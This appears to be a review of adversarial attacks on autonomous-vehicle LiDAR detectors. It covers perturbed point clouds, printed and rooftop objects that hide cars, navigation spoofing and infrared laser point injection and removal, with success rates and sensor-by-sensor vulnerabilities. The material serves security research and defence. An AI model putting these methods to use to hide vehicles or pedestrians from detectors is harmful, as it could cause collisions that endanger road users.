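| Level of evidence | What the experiment includes | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded dataset | Real scans that a program has edited | Whether any scene could produce the edit |
| Simulator | A virtual LiDAR scanning a virtual object | Errors in manufacture, real materials, real noise |
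| Printed object | A real object and a real scanner | Long distances, motion, the rest of the street |
| Moving vehicle | A real LiDAR approaching a real object | Many repetitions, varied weather and traffic |

The attack by Yang and colleagues uses recorded data but keeps each added point on one of the LiDAR's rays. It describes the point by a distance and two angles, fixes the angles and lets the optimisation change only the distance. To hide an object, it adds points in the space above, where they do not block the object's own points. The attacker has white-box access and can add fewer than 100 points.

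On KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, this attack hid 84% of cars and every pedestrian and cyclist from the detector PointPillars. Against SECOND, which uses voxels, it hid about half of each class. Attempts to invent an object succeeded in 31% of cases overall against PointPillars and 72% against SECOND, although the rate for invented cars against SECOND was only 18%. Attacks that obey the ray rule can therefore still succeed often. Yang and colleagues did not run the same attack without the rule, so how much it lowers the success rate is unknown. The changes were not especially small, since the success rate for hiding cars from PointPillars kept rising until about 90 points had been added. No solid object would return points scattered in mid-air like this. The attack would need a laser that can place each point accurately, which Yang and colleagues did not test.

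For solid objects, researchers can test more directly whether small changes are lost. They build a surface from the altered point cloud and sample new points from it. The new points will not match the ones the attacker chose, so the attack still works only if it changed the object's shape.

Wen and colleagues developed a second version of GeoA³ for this purpose. It repeatedly moves points perpendicular to the surface, to deform the object rather than rearrange the points on it. They started with 10,000 points per object, built a mesh from each altered cloud and sampled new points from the mesh. The attack still produced the chosen wrong label in 19.65% of cases with the classifier PointNet, 11.20% with its successor PointNet++ and 8.24% with DGCNN. An earlier attack by Tsai and colleagues (2020), also intended for physical objects, succeeded less often in the same test, at 14.78%, 6.24% and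 4.17%.

Lou and colleagues used a gentler test, in which the defence discards some points at random and leaves the others where they are. Any wrong label counted as a successful attack. The table combines both sets of results for PointNet.

| Attack | Original digital attack | After random removal of points | After meshing and resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues | 99.7% | 84.7% | 14.8% |
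| GeoA³ | 100% | 40.7% | 19.7% (second version) |
| Mesh Attack | 96.6% | 25.7% | not tested |
| HiT-ADV | 100% | 85.0% | not tested |

The attack by Tsai and colleagues withstands the loss of some points but rarely works when all the points change. Part of that gap may arise because the attack aims for a chosen label, which is harder than causing any error. Mesh Attack, a method from 2021, loses almost three quarters of its successes when some points disappear. This is surprising because it deforms a mesh directly and so might be expected to depend less on individual points.

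In the tests by Wen and colleagues, most of the loss came from building the mesh and choosing new points, before anything was printed or scanned. Building the mesh may itself smooth away some of the attack, and the experiment cannot separate that from the effect of choosing new points.

Wen and colleagues then printed 15 objects in resin and scanned them, and PointNet still gave the chosen wrong label for 11. They had picked all 15 from the 19.65% of attacks that had already survived resampling. If the 15 were typical of those survivors, about 14% of the original attacks would have survived the whole process. With so few objects, the underlying success rate after printing could plausibly be anywhere from about a half to nine tenths.

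Lou and colleagues explain why a digital attack weakens when the object is printed and scanned. Some of the attack's strength comes from outliers, which either disappear or become visible distortions of the printed shape. Some comes from moving points without changing the shape, which has no effect after printing because the scanner samples its own points. The rest comes from rotating, shifting or rescaling the whole cloud, which an attacker cannot count on when someone else scans the object. Their attack, HiT-ADV, is designed to avoid relying on any of these by resampling the points and applying an unfavourable rotation, shift and change of scale at every step of the optimisation. They printed and rescanned some of the resulting objects and show successful examples, but give no success rate.

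Some attacks slide points along an object's surface to preserve its shape. If every point stays exactly on the original surface, the altered cloud and the original cloud describe the same object, so printing the attack would reproduce the original. The better such a method preserves the shape, the less the printed object differs from the original.

The printed objects also faced an easier test than they would on a road. Zhu and colleagues note that a 3D scanner may record more than 100,000 points on a car at millimetre resolution, while a LiDAR typically records hundreds or a few thousand.

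### Shapes designed for a LiDAR

An attacker who optimises a mesh from the start, as *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020) does, does not need to turn points into an object, because every candidate is already a solid shape. The paper describes the set-up as easy to reproduce in the real world.

Zhu and colleagues tested this by using largely the same method to generate 200 ornaments against PointPillars and PointRCNN, a detector that works on raw points. Each ornament was meant to hide the car carrying it, and all of them worked in the original digital test at 15 m. When the team placed the ornaments on the back of a car at the same distance in a more realistic driving simulator, only 46% still hid the car from PointPillars and 58% from PointRCNN.

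They attribute the loss mainly to the objects' shape. The optimisation moves the corners of the mesh, but sparse rays mostly hit the faces between the corners. On a jagged surface, a ray that misses a corner by a few centimetres can return a very different distance. At 50 m, rays 0.2° apart are 17.5 cm apart, so any finer detail may appear in one scan but not the next.

AE-Morpher replaces the jagged surface with flat faces around the corners that matter most, and removes much of the rest. A ray that lands slightly off target then returns nearly the same distance. At 15 m, the share of ornaments that still worked rose to 84% for PointPillars and 80% for PointRCNN. But with the sensor one metre further back, the rates fell to 41% and 50.5%, and moving it one metre closer lowered the PointPillars rate to 65%.

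Zhu and colleagues also drove a simulated car towards five ornaments and counted the share of frames in which the driving software Apollo failed to detect the car carrying the ornament. Between 10 m and 2 m, the average was 59% for the original shapes and 98% for the rebuilt ones. When the approaching car was in the next lane and saw the ornament from an angle, the average was 61% for the original shapes and 85% for the rebuilt ones. These are shares of frames for only five ornaments, so they can't be compared directly with the shares of 200 ornaments that worked at one distance.

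The rebuilt ornaments were also smaller. Seen from behind, the originals covered 2.8 m² on average, roughly as much as the back of a car, and the rebuilt ones covered 0.9 m². Limiting the size during the original optimisation had produced ornaments that did not work at all.

The original ornaments were three times as large as the rebuilt ones but survived less well, which counts against the idea that larger changes survive better. Making the important surfaces broad and flat compared with the spacing of the rays helped. In this experiment, the rebuilt ornaments were both easier to realise and somewhat less obtrusive, although a 0.9 m² ornament on the back of a car is still conspicuous.

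Zhu and colleagues report an average success rate of 71.4% over 12 m of motion in real-world LiDAR tests. They cut the objects by hand from cheap sheet material, which suggests that precise manufacturing matters much less for flat shapes than for the jagged ones they replaced.

### Can small changes survive after all?

Averaging over many points reduces the effect of noise. If a dent covers $n$ points and the noise in each is independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the uncertainty in the average depth is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With $\sigma$ at 2 cm, averaging 36 points reduces the uncertainty to a third of the depth of a 1 cm dent. At the ray spacing used above, 36 points cover a patch about 30 cm square at 10 m and about 90 cm square at 30 m. If nothing moves and the software combines ten scans, four points per scan are enough.

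So a broad, shallow change can reach the detector even if it is small by the usual distance measures. Averaging scans cannot recover a pattern in which one point moves forwards and its neighbour moves back, because each scan samples different places. Averaging also leaves any constant sensor error in place, and it is unavailable to a detector that processes each scan separately. The argument for a trade-off therefore holds for fine detail but not for all small changes. Whether broad, shallow changes can deceive a detector is a separate question. The closest evidence comes from the second version of GeoA³, which succeeded in at most a fifth of cases, against classifiers and with far denser points than a LiDAR would supply.

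Small errors can also enter after the LiDAR has measured everything correctly. A car travelling at 30 m/s moves 1.5 m during one turn of a LiDAR that spins 20 times a second. The software corrects for this using an estimate of where the car was when each group of points arrived. An error in that estimate moves the points, even though neither the scene nor the light reaching the LiDAR has changed. *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation* (2021) proposes to cause such errors with false satellite-navigation signals.

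The attack limits the change in position to 10 cm and the change in rotation to 0.01. A change of 0.01 in an entry of a rotation matrix can move a point 30 m away by 30 cm, so the changes to distant points were not especially small. On the easiest group of cars in nuScenes, a public driving dataset, the attack reduced PointRCNN's average precision from 47.44 to 0.19. It also transferred to PointPillar++, a version of PointPillars, where the average over ten kinds of object fell from 35.4 to 14.8.

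Random noise in the car's estimated position and rotation, with standard deviations equal to the attack's limits, did much of the harm that the attack did, cutting the score from 47.44 to 5.66. The attack weakened when the optimisation also penalised changes to the point cloud. The score was 5.66 when the L2 norm of the change was roughly halved, 21.84 when it was reduced to about a twelfth, and 23.65 when it was reduced to about a thirtieth.

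The experiments simulated the distortion in recorded data, without false navigation signals or a test vehicle. They also treated each turn of the LiDAR as lasting 0.5 seconds, rather than the actual 0.05, because nuScenes has labels for only two scans a second. An error that stays the same throughout a turn shifts the whole point cloud without distorting it, so an attacker has to change the false position within the turn, and a shorter turn requires a faster change. A change of 10 cm in 0.05 seconds amounts to an error of 2 m/s in the car's speed. Cars also estimate their motion from inertial sensors and from the LiDAR and camera data themselves, and an attacker would have to get that error past all of them.

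## Visible objects that hide vehicles from LiDAR

An attacker who does not need the attack to be imperceptible can optimise the shape of a solid object instead of altering the recorded points. A LiDAR could scan every shape the optimisation tries, but some would be impossible to build. Research on such objects began around 2019 with shapes that hide only themselves, and within a year it moved on to shapes that hide the car carrying them.

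### An object that hides itself

In *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues describe LiDAR-Adv, a method that reshapes a box until driving software stops reporting it. They targeted Baidu's Apollo 2.0 driving platform. Apollo sorts LiDAR points into a grid of vertical columns and gives its neural network eight numbers for each column, such as the count of points and their mean height. The network scores the columns, and later steps group them into obstacles. Apollo keeps a group only if its average confidence exceeds 0.1 and it contains more than three points.

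To improve the shape step by step, the attacker needs to know how a small movement of each vertex (corner) of the mesh changes the final score. Two stages of the process make this hard.

One is the scan itself. LiDAR-Adv replaces the sensor with a differentiable renderer, a program that simulates the scan and can also calculate how the result changes when the object does. Suppose a ray leaves the sensor in direction $d$ and hits a triangle that has a corner at $v$ and a perpendicular $n$. The measured distance is

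$$r = \frac{n \cdot v}{n \cdot d},$$

which changes smoothly as the triangle moves. The ray directions come from a real recording. The program also deletes the background points that the object would block.

The other problem is how points are counted in each cell. Moving a point within its cell leaves the count unchanged, and moving it across the border changes the count abruptly by one, so the count can't be used to work out which way to move the point. LiDAR-Adv uses a soft count that shares each point among neighbouring cells according to distance. Along one axis, a point 30% of the way from one cell's centre to the next adds 0.7 to the first cell and 0.3 to the second, and any small movement changes both numbers. Apollo uses the ordinary count, so a shape that fools the approximation may fail against the real software. Cao and colleagues therefore made the sharing more abrupt to bring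 the two counts closer.

The optimisation lowers the detector's confidence in the object while keeping down a second quantity,

$$\sum_i \sum_{q \in N(i)} \lVert \Delta v_i - \Delta v_q \rVert^2 + \beta \sum_i \lVert \Delta v_i \rVert^2,$$

where $\Delta v_i$ is the movement of vertex $i$, $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours and $\beta$ is a weight. The first sum is small when neighbouring vertices move together, and the second limits how far they move.

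The method hid a 50 cm object in 32 of 45 combinations of position and orientation (71%) and a 75 cm object in 23 (51%). A black-box search hid them in 62% and 36% of combinations, respectively. The larger object was harder to hide, presumably because it returned more points indicating that something was there.

Cao and colleagues then printed an object at full size, put it on a road and drove a LiDAR-equipped car past it. When they ran Apollo on the recordings, it missed the object in all 36 frames and missed a plain box of the same size in 6 of 18. The difference is large, but frames from one drive look much alike, so they are far weaker evidence than 36 separate trials would be. A car fooled this way runs into a box-sized object, which is less serious than running into another car.

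### An object that hides the car beneath it

In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) put the object on a car's roof and tried to make the detector miss the whole car. They chose the roof because gravity keeps the object in place, other vehicles rarely block the view of it, and people already carry furniture, canoes and bicycles there. They also wanted a universal shape that would work on many cars in many scenes, whereas LiDAR-Adv had optimised for a few frames.

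The shape starts as a slightly flattened sphere made of 320 triangles with 162 vertices. From its initial position $v_i^0$, each vertex moves to

$$v_i = R\,(v_i^0 + \Delta v_i) + t,$$

where $\Delta v_i$ is the vertex's own movement, $R$ turns the whole object and $t$ shifts it. No vertex may lie more than 70 cm from the centre along either horizontal axis or 50 cm vertically, so the object always fits into a space 1.4 m wide, 1.4 m long and 1 m high. The shift may be up to 10 cm horizontally and must be zero vertically, because otherwise the optimisation could sink the object into the roof or leave it hovering. The initial sphere has a volume of about one cubic metre.

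Tu and colleagues inserted the object into recordings from KITTI. A recorded car has points only on the sides that faced the sensor, so they fitted a computer model of a car to those points, took the model's top 20 cm as the roof and placed the object at its centre. A ray-casting program then calculated where the LiDAR's rays would hit the object and added those points to the scan. Unlike LiDAR-Adv, the procedure they describe does not delete the recorded points behind the object, so some rays could end up with two points. This may matter little for an object on a roof, which often has only sky or distant buildings behind it.

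The quantity to minimise has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{y,s} \mathrm{IoU}(y^*, y)\,\log(1-s) \;+\; \lambda \sum_i \Bigl\lVert v_i - \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} v_j \Bigr\rVert^2 .$$

The first part has the same form as in an attack that moves points. It sums over every proposed box $y$ whose confidence $s$ and overlap with the car's true box $y^*$ both exceed 0.1. Detectors typically propose many overlapping boxes for one car and report the best, so if an attacker suppressed only that one, the next best would replace it. A proposal with an overlap of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 adds 1.84 to the sum, and lowering its confidence to 0.5 cuts that to 0.55. A proposal with an overlap of 0.2 adds only 0.46 at a confidence of 0.9, so the search concentrates on boxes that are both confident and well placed.

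The second part is the Laplacian smoothness loss. It compares each vertex with the average position of its neighbours, so it penalises spikes more than gentle curves. LiDAR-Adv's version compares the vertices' movements rather than their positions, so a rough starting shape can stay rough without penalty.

Tu and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to 0.001. If positions are in metres, a vertex that sticks out 10 cm from the average of its neighbours adds only about 0.00001 to the total, compared with 1.84 from one good proposal. The penalty may therefore do little to prevent spikes. That would fit the results of Zhu and colleagues, whose ornaments were made by largely the same method and lost much of their effect because of jagged surfaces.

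The main target was PIXOR, a detector that represents the scene from above as a grid of cells marked occupied or empty. An occupied cell stays occupied when a point inside it moves slightly, which leaves no gradient to follow, so Tu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm. It keeps 16 candidate shapes, tests each on a sample of scenes, retains the best and replaces the others with randomly altered combinations of the existing ones. The genetic algorithm did about as well as a white-box attack on a variant of PIXOR that allows both kinds of search because it records the density of points in each cell. An attacker would therefore not need access to the model's internals, but would need a copy of the detector to query many times.

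The team optimised each object on 6,864 recorded cars and tested it on another 6,544. They counted a car as hidden if the detector located it with a bird's-eye-view IoU above 0.7 before the object was added but not afterwards. The table shows how many cars each object hid from the detector it was designed for and from two others.

| Object designed for | Hidden from PIXOR | Hidden from PointRCNN | Hidden from PointPillars |
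|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR | 77.3% | 20.1% | 8.2% |
| PointRCNN | 33.3% | 32.3% | 20.5% |
| PointPillars | 54.9% | 28.4% | 57.5% |

The 80% success rate in the paper's abstract matches the 80.9% achieved against the density variant of PIXOR. The initial sphere was the same size as the optimised object but had little effect on that variant, so the success came from the optimised shape.

The object designed for PIXOR hid few cars from PointPillars, but the one designed for PointPillars worked fairly well against PIXOR. Tu and colleagues suspect that detectors which analyse individual points before flattening the scene cope better with rooftop objects. To test this, they gave PIXOR the input stage of PointPillars without changing the rest of its architecture, and it became much harder to fool. *OBJVanish* also reports that varying a single object did not produce attacks that worked across detectors.

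PointRCNN resisted the attack best. The attack's success rate was close to zero near the sensor and rose with distance. PointRCNN proposes a box for every point, and a nearby car has so many points that the attack would have to suppress a great many proposals. PointRCNN might therefore detect a hidden car late rather than miss it entirely, and how dangerous that is depends on the braking distance. Nearby cars were the easiest to hide from the density version of PIXOR but the hardest to hide from the occupied-or-empty version.

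### The cost of looking ordinary

People would easily notice a lump over a metre wide on a car's roof and struggle to explain it, so Tu and colleagues repeated the attack on PIXOR with six common objects from ShapeNet, a public collection of computer-designed shapes. They let each vertex move by up to 3 cm and the whole object turn freely about a vertical axis and shift by up to 10 cm. The last two columns show the results after they retrained the detector to resist such attacks.

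| Object on the roof | Unaltered | Optimised | Optimised, detector retrained with random objects | Optimised, detector retrained with adversarial objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | – | 77.3% | 14.4% | 10.8% |
| Couch | 23.3% | 68.6% | 12.4% | 5.6% |
| Canoe | 26.9% | 59.5% | 19.6% | 18.7% |
| Cabinet | 20.7% | 54.1% | 7.3% | 5.3% |
| Table | 18.9% | 48.0% | 11.5% | 4.9% |
| Bike | 19.6% | 32.4% | 14.0% | 11.4% |
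| Chair | 14.1% | 23.3% | 6.6% | 6.3% |

The couch did 9 percentage points worse than the free-form object, and the chair did 54 points worse. Both had the same 3 cm limit, so the loss from using an ordinary-looking object depended heavily on which object the attacker chose. Shape may explain the difference, since couches and cabinets have broad, closed surfaces, while many rays pass through a bike or between the legs of a chair. Size may also explain it, since the chair was the smallest of the six objects seen from above. The experiment does not separate these explanations, and the free-form object had size limits of its own, so the 9 and 54 points are only rough measures of the loss from looking ordinary.

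The couch is also the best evidence so far that shallow changes to a shape can deceive a detector. Its success rate almost tripled although no part of its surface moved more than 3 cm. But some of that increase may have come from turning the couch, because the table compares the original couch in its original position with the altered couch in its final one. The difference matters because an attacker could easily turn a couch, while reproducing its altered surface would take careful work. The simulated rays also met the mesh at exact positions, whereas a real LiDAR adds range noise of a similar order to the changes.

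Tu and colleagues describe the altered objects as unambiguous to a human. They checked this with a PointNet classifier, which recognised the altered objects about as reliably as the originals (93.8% against 93.1% for the couch, and 92.3% against 94.4% for the bike). No people took part in the test. It measures whether a couch still has the shape of a couch, but an onlooker might recognise the object immediately and still find it odd. Changes 3 cm deep would also be more noticeable on a cabinet door or the hull of a canoe than on a couch.

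Unaltered objects on the roof hid between 14% and 27% of the cars, so this could happen without an attacker, for example when someone is moving house. An attacker could also start with an ordinary object, such as a canoe, that would not look suspicious on a roof. Some of these cars may not have been hidden in a dangerous sense, because a detector that mistook the 3.5 m canoe for part of the car could have drawn a box that overlapped the true one by less than 0.7.

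### Retraining the detector

Cars with large objects on the roof are rare in KITTI, so Tu and colleagues retrained PIXOR in two ways to compensate. Data augmentation, the simpler method, put a random closed shape on the roof of one car in every training scene. Adversarial training also optimised the shape against the detector, taking one step for each step of the detector's training, and replaced it with a new random shape every 30 steps. The team then optimised new objects against each retrained detector, a harder test than reusing the old ones.

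Data augmentation cut the success rate of the free-form object from 77.3% to 14.4%, and adversarial training cut it to 10.8%. The detector's average precision on ordinary KITTI scenes hardly changed, going from 74.37 to 74.92 with data augmentation and 73.97 with adversarial training. With either method, each of the six optimised objects hid fewer cars than its unaltered version had hidden from the original detector. Much of the original weakness therefore seems to have come from a lack of rooftop loads in the training data, and a detector trained with random shapes could handle most objects designed to fool it.

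After retraining, the canoe was the most effective object, at 19.6% and 18.7%. The random training shapes were fairly compact, so they may have prepared the detector poorly for a long, thin object.

The detector is trained and tested on loads in the same place, so the results do not show that the defence works against an object hung on the back of the car, as in Zhu and colleagues' attack. In *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that such training depends on knowing the type of attack in advance. They also judge that defences of this kind have reduced success rates only marginally, although the fall here, from 77.3% to 14.4%, is far more than marginal.

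### A plain sphere for comparison

Cheng and colleagues re-examined the rooftop object in 2025, because few earlier teams had shared their code and differences in hardware made results hard to compare. They tested five detectors. PointPillars and SECOND produce their boxes in one stage, while PointRCNN, PV-RCNN and Voxel R-CNN refine them in a second. They reran the method of Tu and colleagues with its original settings, then tried other formulas for the detection loss and a simpler optimiser. As a control, they tested the initial sphere without optimising it.

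On KITTI, the rerun method had a much smaller effect than in 2020. It lowered PointPillars' bird's-eye-view average precision by 12.2%, whereas Tu and colleagues had reported hiding 57.5% of cars from the same type of detector. The difference in measures probably does not explain the whole gap, because when a detector makes few false detections, hiding half the cars it had found also roughly halves its average precision. Cheng and colleagues used publicly available trained models, set every point's reflected intensity to zero and optimised by gradient rather than with a genetic algorithm. Any of these choices could have contributed to the gap.

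Their own best object did better, with a 23.6% loss for PointPillars against 7.1% for the plain sphere. The next table gives the losses in average precision for the other four detectors. The CARLA figures come from artificial recordings made in the CARLA driving simulator to resemble KITTI. The same objects were used, still optimised on KITTI.

| Detector | KITTI: plain sphere | KITTI: 2020 method | KITTI: best new object | CARLA: plain sphere | CARLA: 2020 method | CARLA: best new object |
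|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 10.2% | 15.5% | 26.7% | 33.5% | 35.8% | 46.0% |
| PV-RCNN | 6.5% | 2.3% | 14.0% | 37.9% | 25.4% | 37.6% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 1.2% | 13.1% | 15.0% | 29.1% | 27.3% | 29.0% |
| SECOND | 1.3% | 3.3% | 7.8% | 43.9% | 38.8% | 43.0% |

In CARLA, the plain sphere was as effective as the best optimised shape on three of these four detectors, and more effective than the 2020 method. The optimised shapes may have overfitted to KITTI's recordings and lost their advantage elsewhere. Alternatively, detectors trained on KITTI may have such low confidence in simulated scenes that any large object on a roof disrupts detection. Either way, an adversarial object's success rate means little without the rate for an ordinary object of the same size.

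Optimisation still helped against PointPillars when Cheng and colleagues tested their objects in simulated driving. In a scene where a car cuts in ahead, the detector's score (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.61 with an empty roof, 0.58 with the sphere and 0.33 with the better of their two optimised objects. When they added random noise to the scene, the score with an empty roof oddly rose to 0.73, while the sphere alone now lowered it to 0.41 and the best optimised object to 0.17. The optimised objects were at least as harmful with noise as without it, although noise would be expected to blur an attack that depended on fine detail.

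### Is there a smooth trade-off?

Cheng and colleagues plotted the success of white-box attacks against four measures that they group under "invisibility": how far the object's vertices had moved from the initial sphere, the smoothness of its surface, its volume, and its area seen from above. None of the four had a clear relation to success, so more visible objects did not consistently hide more cars.

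The results differed when the objects were tested on detectors other than the one they had been optimised against. Movement, smoothness and volume again had no consistent effect, but objects with a larger area seen from above transferred better when the score compared bounding boxes from above. An attacker who does not know the target detector therefore has a reason to make the object wider.

This is limited evidence against a trade-off, because all the objects started from similar spheres under the same limits and may have been too alike for a relation to show. When Cheng and colleagues varied the radius of the initial sphere in a separate test, larger spheres worked better. PointPillars was the most sensitive to size and PointRCNN the least.

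The measures also have little to do with what people notice. The first one uses the sphere as its starting point, so a plain sphere gets a perfect score of zero, although people would notice a one-cubic-metre ball on the roof of a hatchback. Area seen from above is a poor guide too, since pedestrians see a car from the side. A wide, flat load would be less conspicuous from that angle, but a LiDAR mounted at about roof height also sees it edge-on. The scan lines of KITTI's sensor are about 0.4° apart, which is 14 cm at 20 m, so they could easily miss a thin board.

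The couch hid almost three times as many cars as the chair, although both could be changed by the same amount and people recognise both as furniture. This suggests that a single curve is not the best way to describe the trade-off between hiding cars and avoiding suspicion. The attacker mainly chooses a kind of object, and some kinds hide more cars without looking any more suspicious. Within one kind, a larger object may well hide more cars and attract more attention.

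Cheng and colleagues also say that neither size limits nor smoothness adequately captures what an attacker can physically make. For example, if the corner vertex of a cabinet has three neighbours 20 cm away along the three edges, it lies 11.5 cm from their average position. A smoothness penalty treats this as a considerable spike, although the corner is easy to make with a saw. A smooth, curved shell a millimetre thick would incur hardly any penalty but could collapse in the wind at 50 km/h. The penalty doesn't account for weight, strength or how to fasten the object to the car. The ornaments that Zhu and colleagues rebuilt from flat faces had many sharp edges, but were easier to make and more effective than the originals.

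Most of these experiments also leave out the object's material. Tu and colleagues chose versions of the detectors that ignore reflected intensity, and Cheng and colleagues set it to zero because its values vary so much between sensors.

### Tests on real hardware

Tu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could 3D print the mesh and place it on any vehicle, but they did not scan a physical object. Their success rates of 77.3% for the free-form object and 68.6% for the couch come from inserting simulated objects into LiDAR recordings.

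Zhu and colleagues obtained the strongest physical result, hiding a real car most of the time with rebuilt ornaments. A control car with a harmless ornament did not deceive the detector, so in that test the ornament's shape made the difference, not merely its presence. The attacker has to know where the LiDAR sits on the approaching vehicle and how far apart its rays are, and could learn this from the manufacturer's manual and by looking at a similar car.

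Cheng and colleagues printed one of their objects, put it on a small car and scanned it with a real LiDAR. They present this as a demonstration and give no success rate. They left physical tests out of their standard protocol because these are expensive and hard to repeat identically. In 2019, Cao and colleagues drove past a printed object, but it hid only itself rather than a vehicle.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a full-scale replication of the 2020 rooftop object. Newer tools for testing detectors do not always include objects. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026) can connect to any LiDAR detector and attack it automatically. Its four attacks on detectors move, remove, add or otherwise modify recorded points, so a developer who relied on it alone would not learn how the detector handles a physical object, such as a couch, on a vehicle's roof.

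## Infrared laser attacks that people cannot see

An infrared laser at the LiDAR's wavelength can add thousands of points to a scan, or remove them, without producing anything people can see. The attacker therefore has nothing to disguise, whereas an object placed on a car's roof has to look ordinary to avoid suspicion. This makes infrared lasers the main counterexample to a simple trade-off between imperceptibility and physical realisability.

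Such an attack is practical only if the light reaches the sensor at the right moments. In 2015 researchers managed this in a laboratory with a stationary sensor facing a wall one metre away. Ten years later another team did it to a car travelling at 60 km/h.

### How light adds and removes points

Suppose an attacker at distance $d$ detects one of a LiDAR's pulses and answers after a delay $\tau$. The light takes $d/c$ to reach the attacker and $d/c$ to return, so the sensor records a point at

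$$r = \frac{c}{2}\left(\frac{2d}{c} + \tau\right) = d + \frac{c\,\tau}{2}.$$

An attacker who sends light only after receiving a LiDAR pulse cannot place a false point closer to the LiDAR than the attacking device, because the delay cannot be negative. To place one closer, the attacker has to predict when the LiDAR will fire and send light before its pulse arrives. Many older sensors fire on a fixed schedule that an attacker can learn. Researchers call an attack that follows this schedule synchronised. The sensor assigns each return to the ray it has just fired, so a synchronised attacker can also place points in directions other than that of the attacking laser.

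Many sensors keep only the strongest return, so a false pulse that is stronger than the true reflection replaces it and moves the measured point off the object's surface. Many LiDARs also ignore returns from below a minimum distance, so a synchronised attacker can make the software discard the point by moving it that close to the sensor.

High-frequency removal does not require synchronisation with the LiDAR. The attacker sends pulses more often than the LiDAR fires, so at least one false pulse arrives during each measurement. If these pulses are a time $T$ apart, the first arrives at a random moment within time $T$ of the measurement's start, and the false distance is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $cT/2$. The object's points scatter along their rays, and its shape disappears.

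### From ten points to a whole car

Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues (2015), in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, attacked an ibeo LUX 3, an automotive LiDAR with four scan lines and a range of up to 200 m. They created false echoes at 20 and 50 m by answering its pulses, and produced copies of a wall at 40, 50 and 70 m by adjusting the delay. The sensor's tracking software classified the copies as large unknown objects and sometimes as cars. It gave one copy three different identity numbers within half a second, so it did not follow the copy as a single object. The real wall remained in the data as the first echo.

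They report no success rate and could not place a false object closer than 20 m. They attribute this limit to a 64 ns delay in their cables and circuits, but by the formula above that delay adds only about 10 m, so something else probably contributed.

Shin, Kim and colleagues introduced synchronised spoofing in *Illusion and Dazzle* (2017), targeting the Velodyne VLP-16, which became the standard sensor for such experiments. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues report in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023) that the 2017 spoofing created about ten false points, and that flooding the sensor with continuous light made a 41 by 42 cm metal plate vanish for less than four seconds. They estimate that continuous light needs roughly ten times the average power of high-frequency pulses for a similar effect.

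A real car close in front of a VLP-16 returns about 2,000 points across 15° of the horizon, so ten points are far too few to imitate one. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-Based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao, Xiao and colleagues could inject 60 points, so they searched for arrangements that the detector in Baidu's Apollo software would mistake for an obstacle. The search required white-box access. The resulting attack produced a false obstacle 2 to 8 m in front of the vehicle, according to *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), and *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) lists a claimed success rate of 75%.

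In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun and colleagues (2020) raised the number of stable false points on the VLP-16 to 200. By using patterns shaped like part of a vehicle's surface, they also made the attack work without access to the model's internals. They point out that a false obstacle could do harm without causing a crash, by holding a car at a traffic light and blocking the road. According to the comparison in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025), the physical tests of 2017 and 2020 reached no further than 5 m.

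The injection studies of 2019 and 2020 assumed that the laser could put each point where the calculation required, but nobody had measured how accurately it could do so. The 75% figure therefore describes how Apollo's detector responds to a pattern of points, not how often a laser can produce that pattern on a road.

In *You Can't See Me* (2023), Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues turned from adding objects to hiding them. Their physical removal attack moved about 4,000 of the VLP-16's points to below the sensor's minimum distance, enough to hide a pedestrian. It worked at up to 10 m and on a target moving at up to 5 km/h. Outdoors, it moved fewer than 1,800 points at 4 m and fewer than 1,000 at 8 m, which the team attributed to daylight. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues suspect that the earlier beam had spread out. They removed the limitation with a better-focused beam and injected more points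 outdoors than indoors.

### Which assumptions failed on newer sensors

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues examined nine LiDARs released between 2016 and 2021, while earlier spoofing studies had tested one model each. From 10 m away, they injected more than 6,500 points into the VLP-16's scans across a horizontal angle of 84°, and reproduced the outlines of a car, a person and written text. Individual points were off by about 10 cm. The whole pattern also jumped by about 35 cm from one scan to the next, which corresponds to a timing error of 2.3 ns.

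This showed that an attacker does not need a weakness in the detector, contrary to earlier belief. Someone who can inject 6,500 points can copy the 2,000 points of a real car, and a detector that identifies the copy as a car is working as intended. The result also invalidates the assumption behind some software defences that a spoofer could never produce a complete car.

Of the seven sensors tested for injection, only the VLP-16 allowed an attacker to place a chosen pattern of false points. Its successor, the VLP-32c, fires two lasers at once, and a broad false pulse reaches both receivers, so false points appear in pairs at the same distance. The newer sensors vary the time between firings or code their pulses. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop LiDARs from interfering with one another, but they also hinder attackers.

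With random timing, the attacker no longer knows when the next pulse will leave. A guess that is off by $\Delta t$ moves the false point by $c\,\Delta t/2$ along its ray. The spread in the table below is the standard deviation of this error. For the five newer sensors, from the Helios 5515 down, the injected points are random. The last column gives the points lost to high-frequency removal.

| Sensor | Protective feature | Spread | Points injected | Points removed |
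|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | none | – | 6,523 | 5,358 |
| VLP-32c | fires in pairs | – | 9,711 | 8,778 |
| Helios 5515 | random timing | 1.5 m | 3,203 | 4,108 |
| RealSense L515 | random timing | 7.5 m | 321 | 206,000 |
| Livox Horizon | random timing | 26 m | 19,182 | 19,200 |
| Ouster OS1-32 | random timing | 33 m | 28 | 28 |
| Hesai XT32 | coded pulses | – | 113 | 113 |

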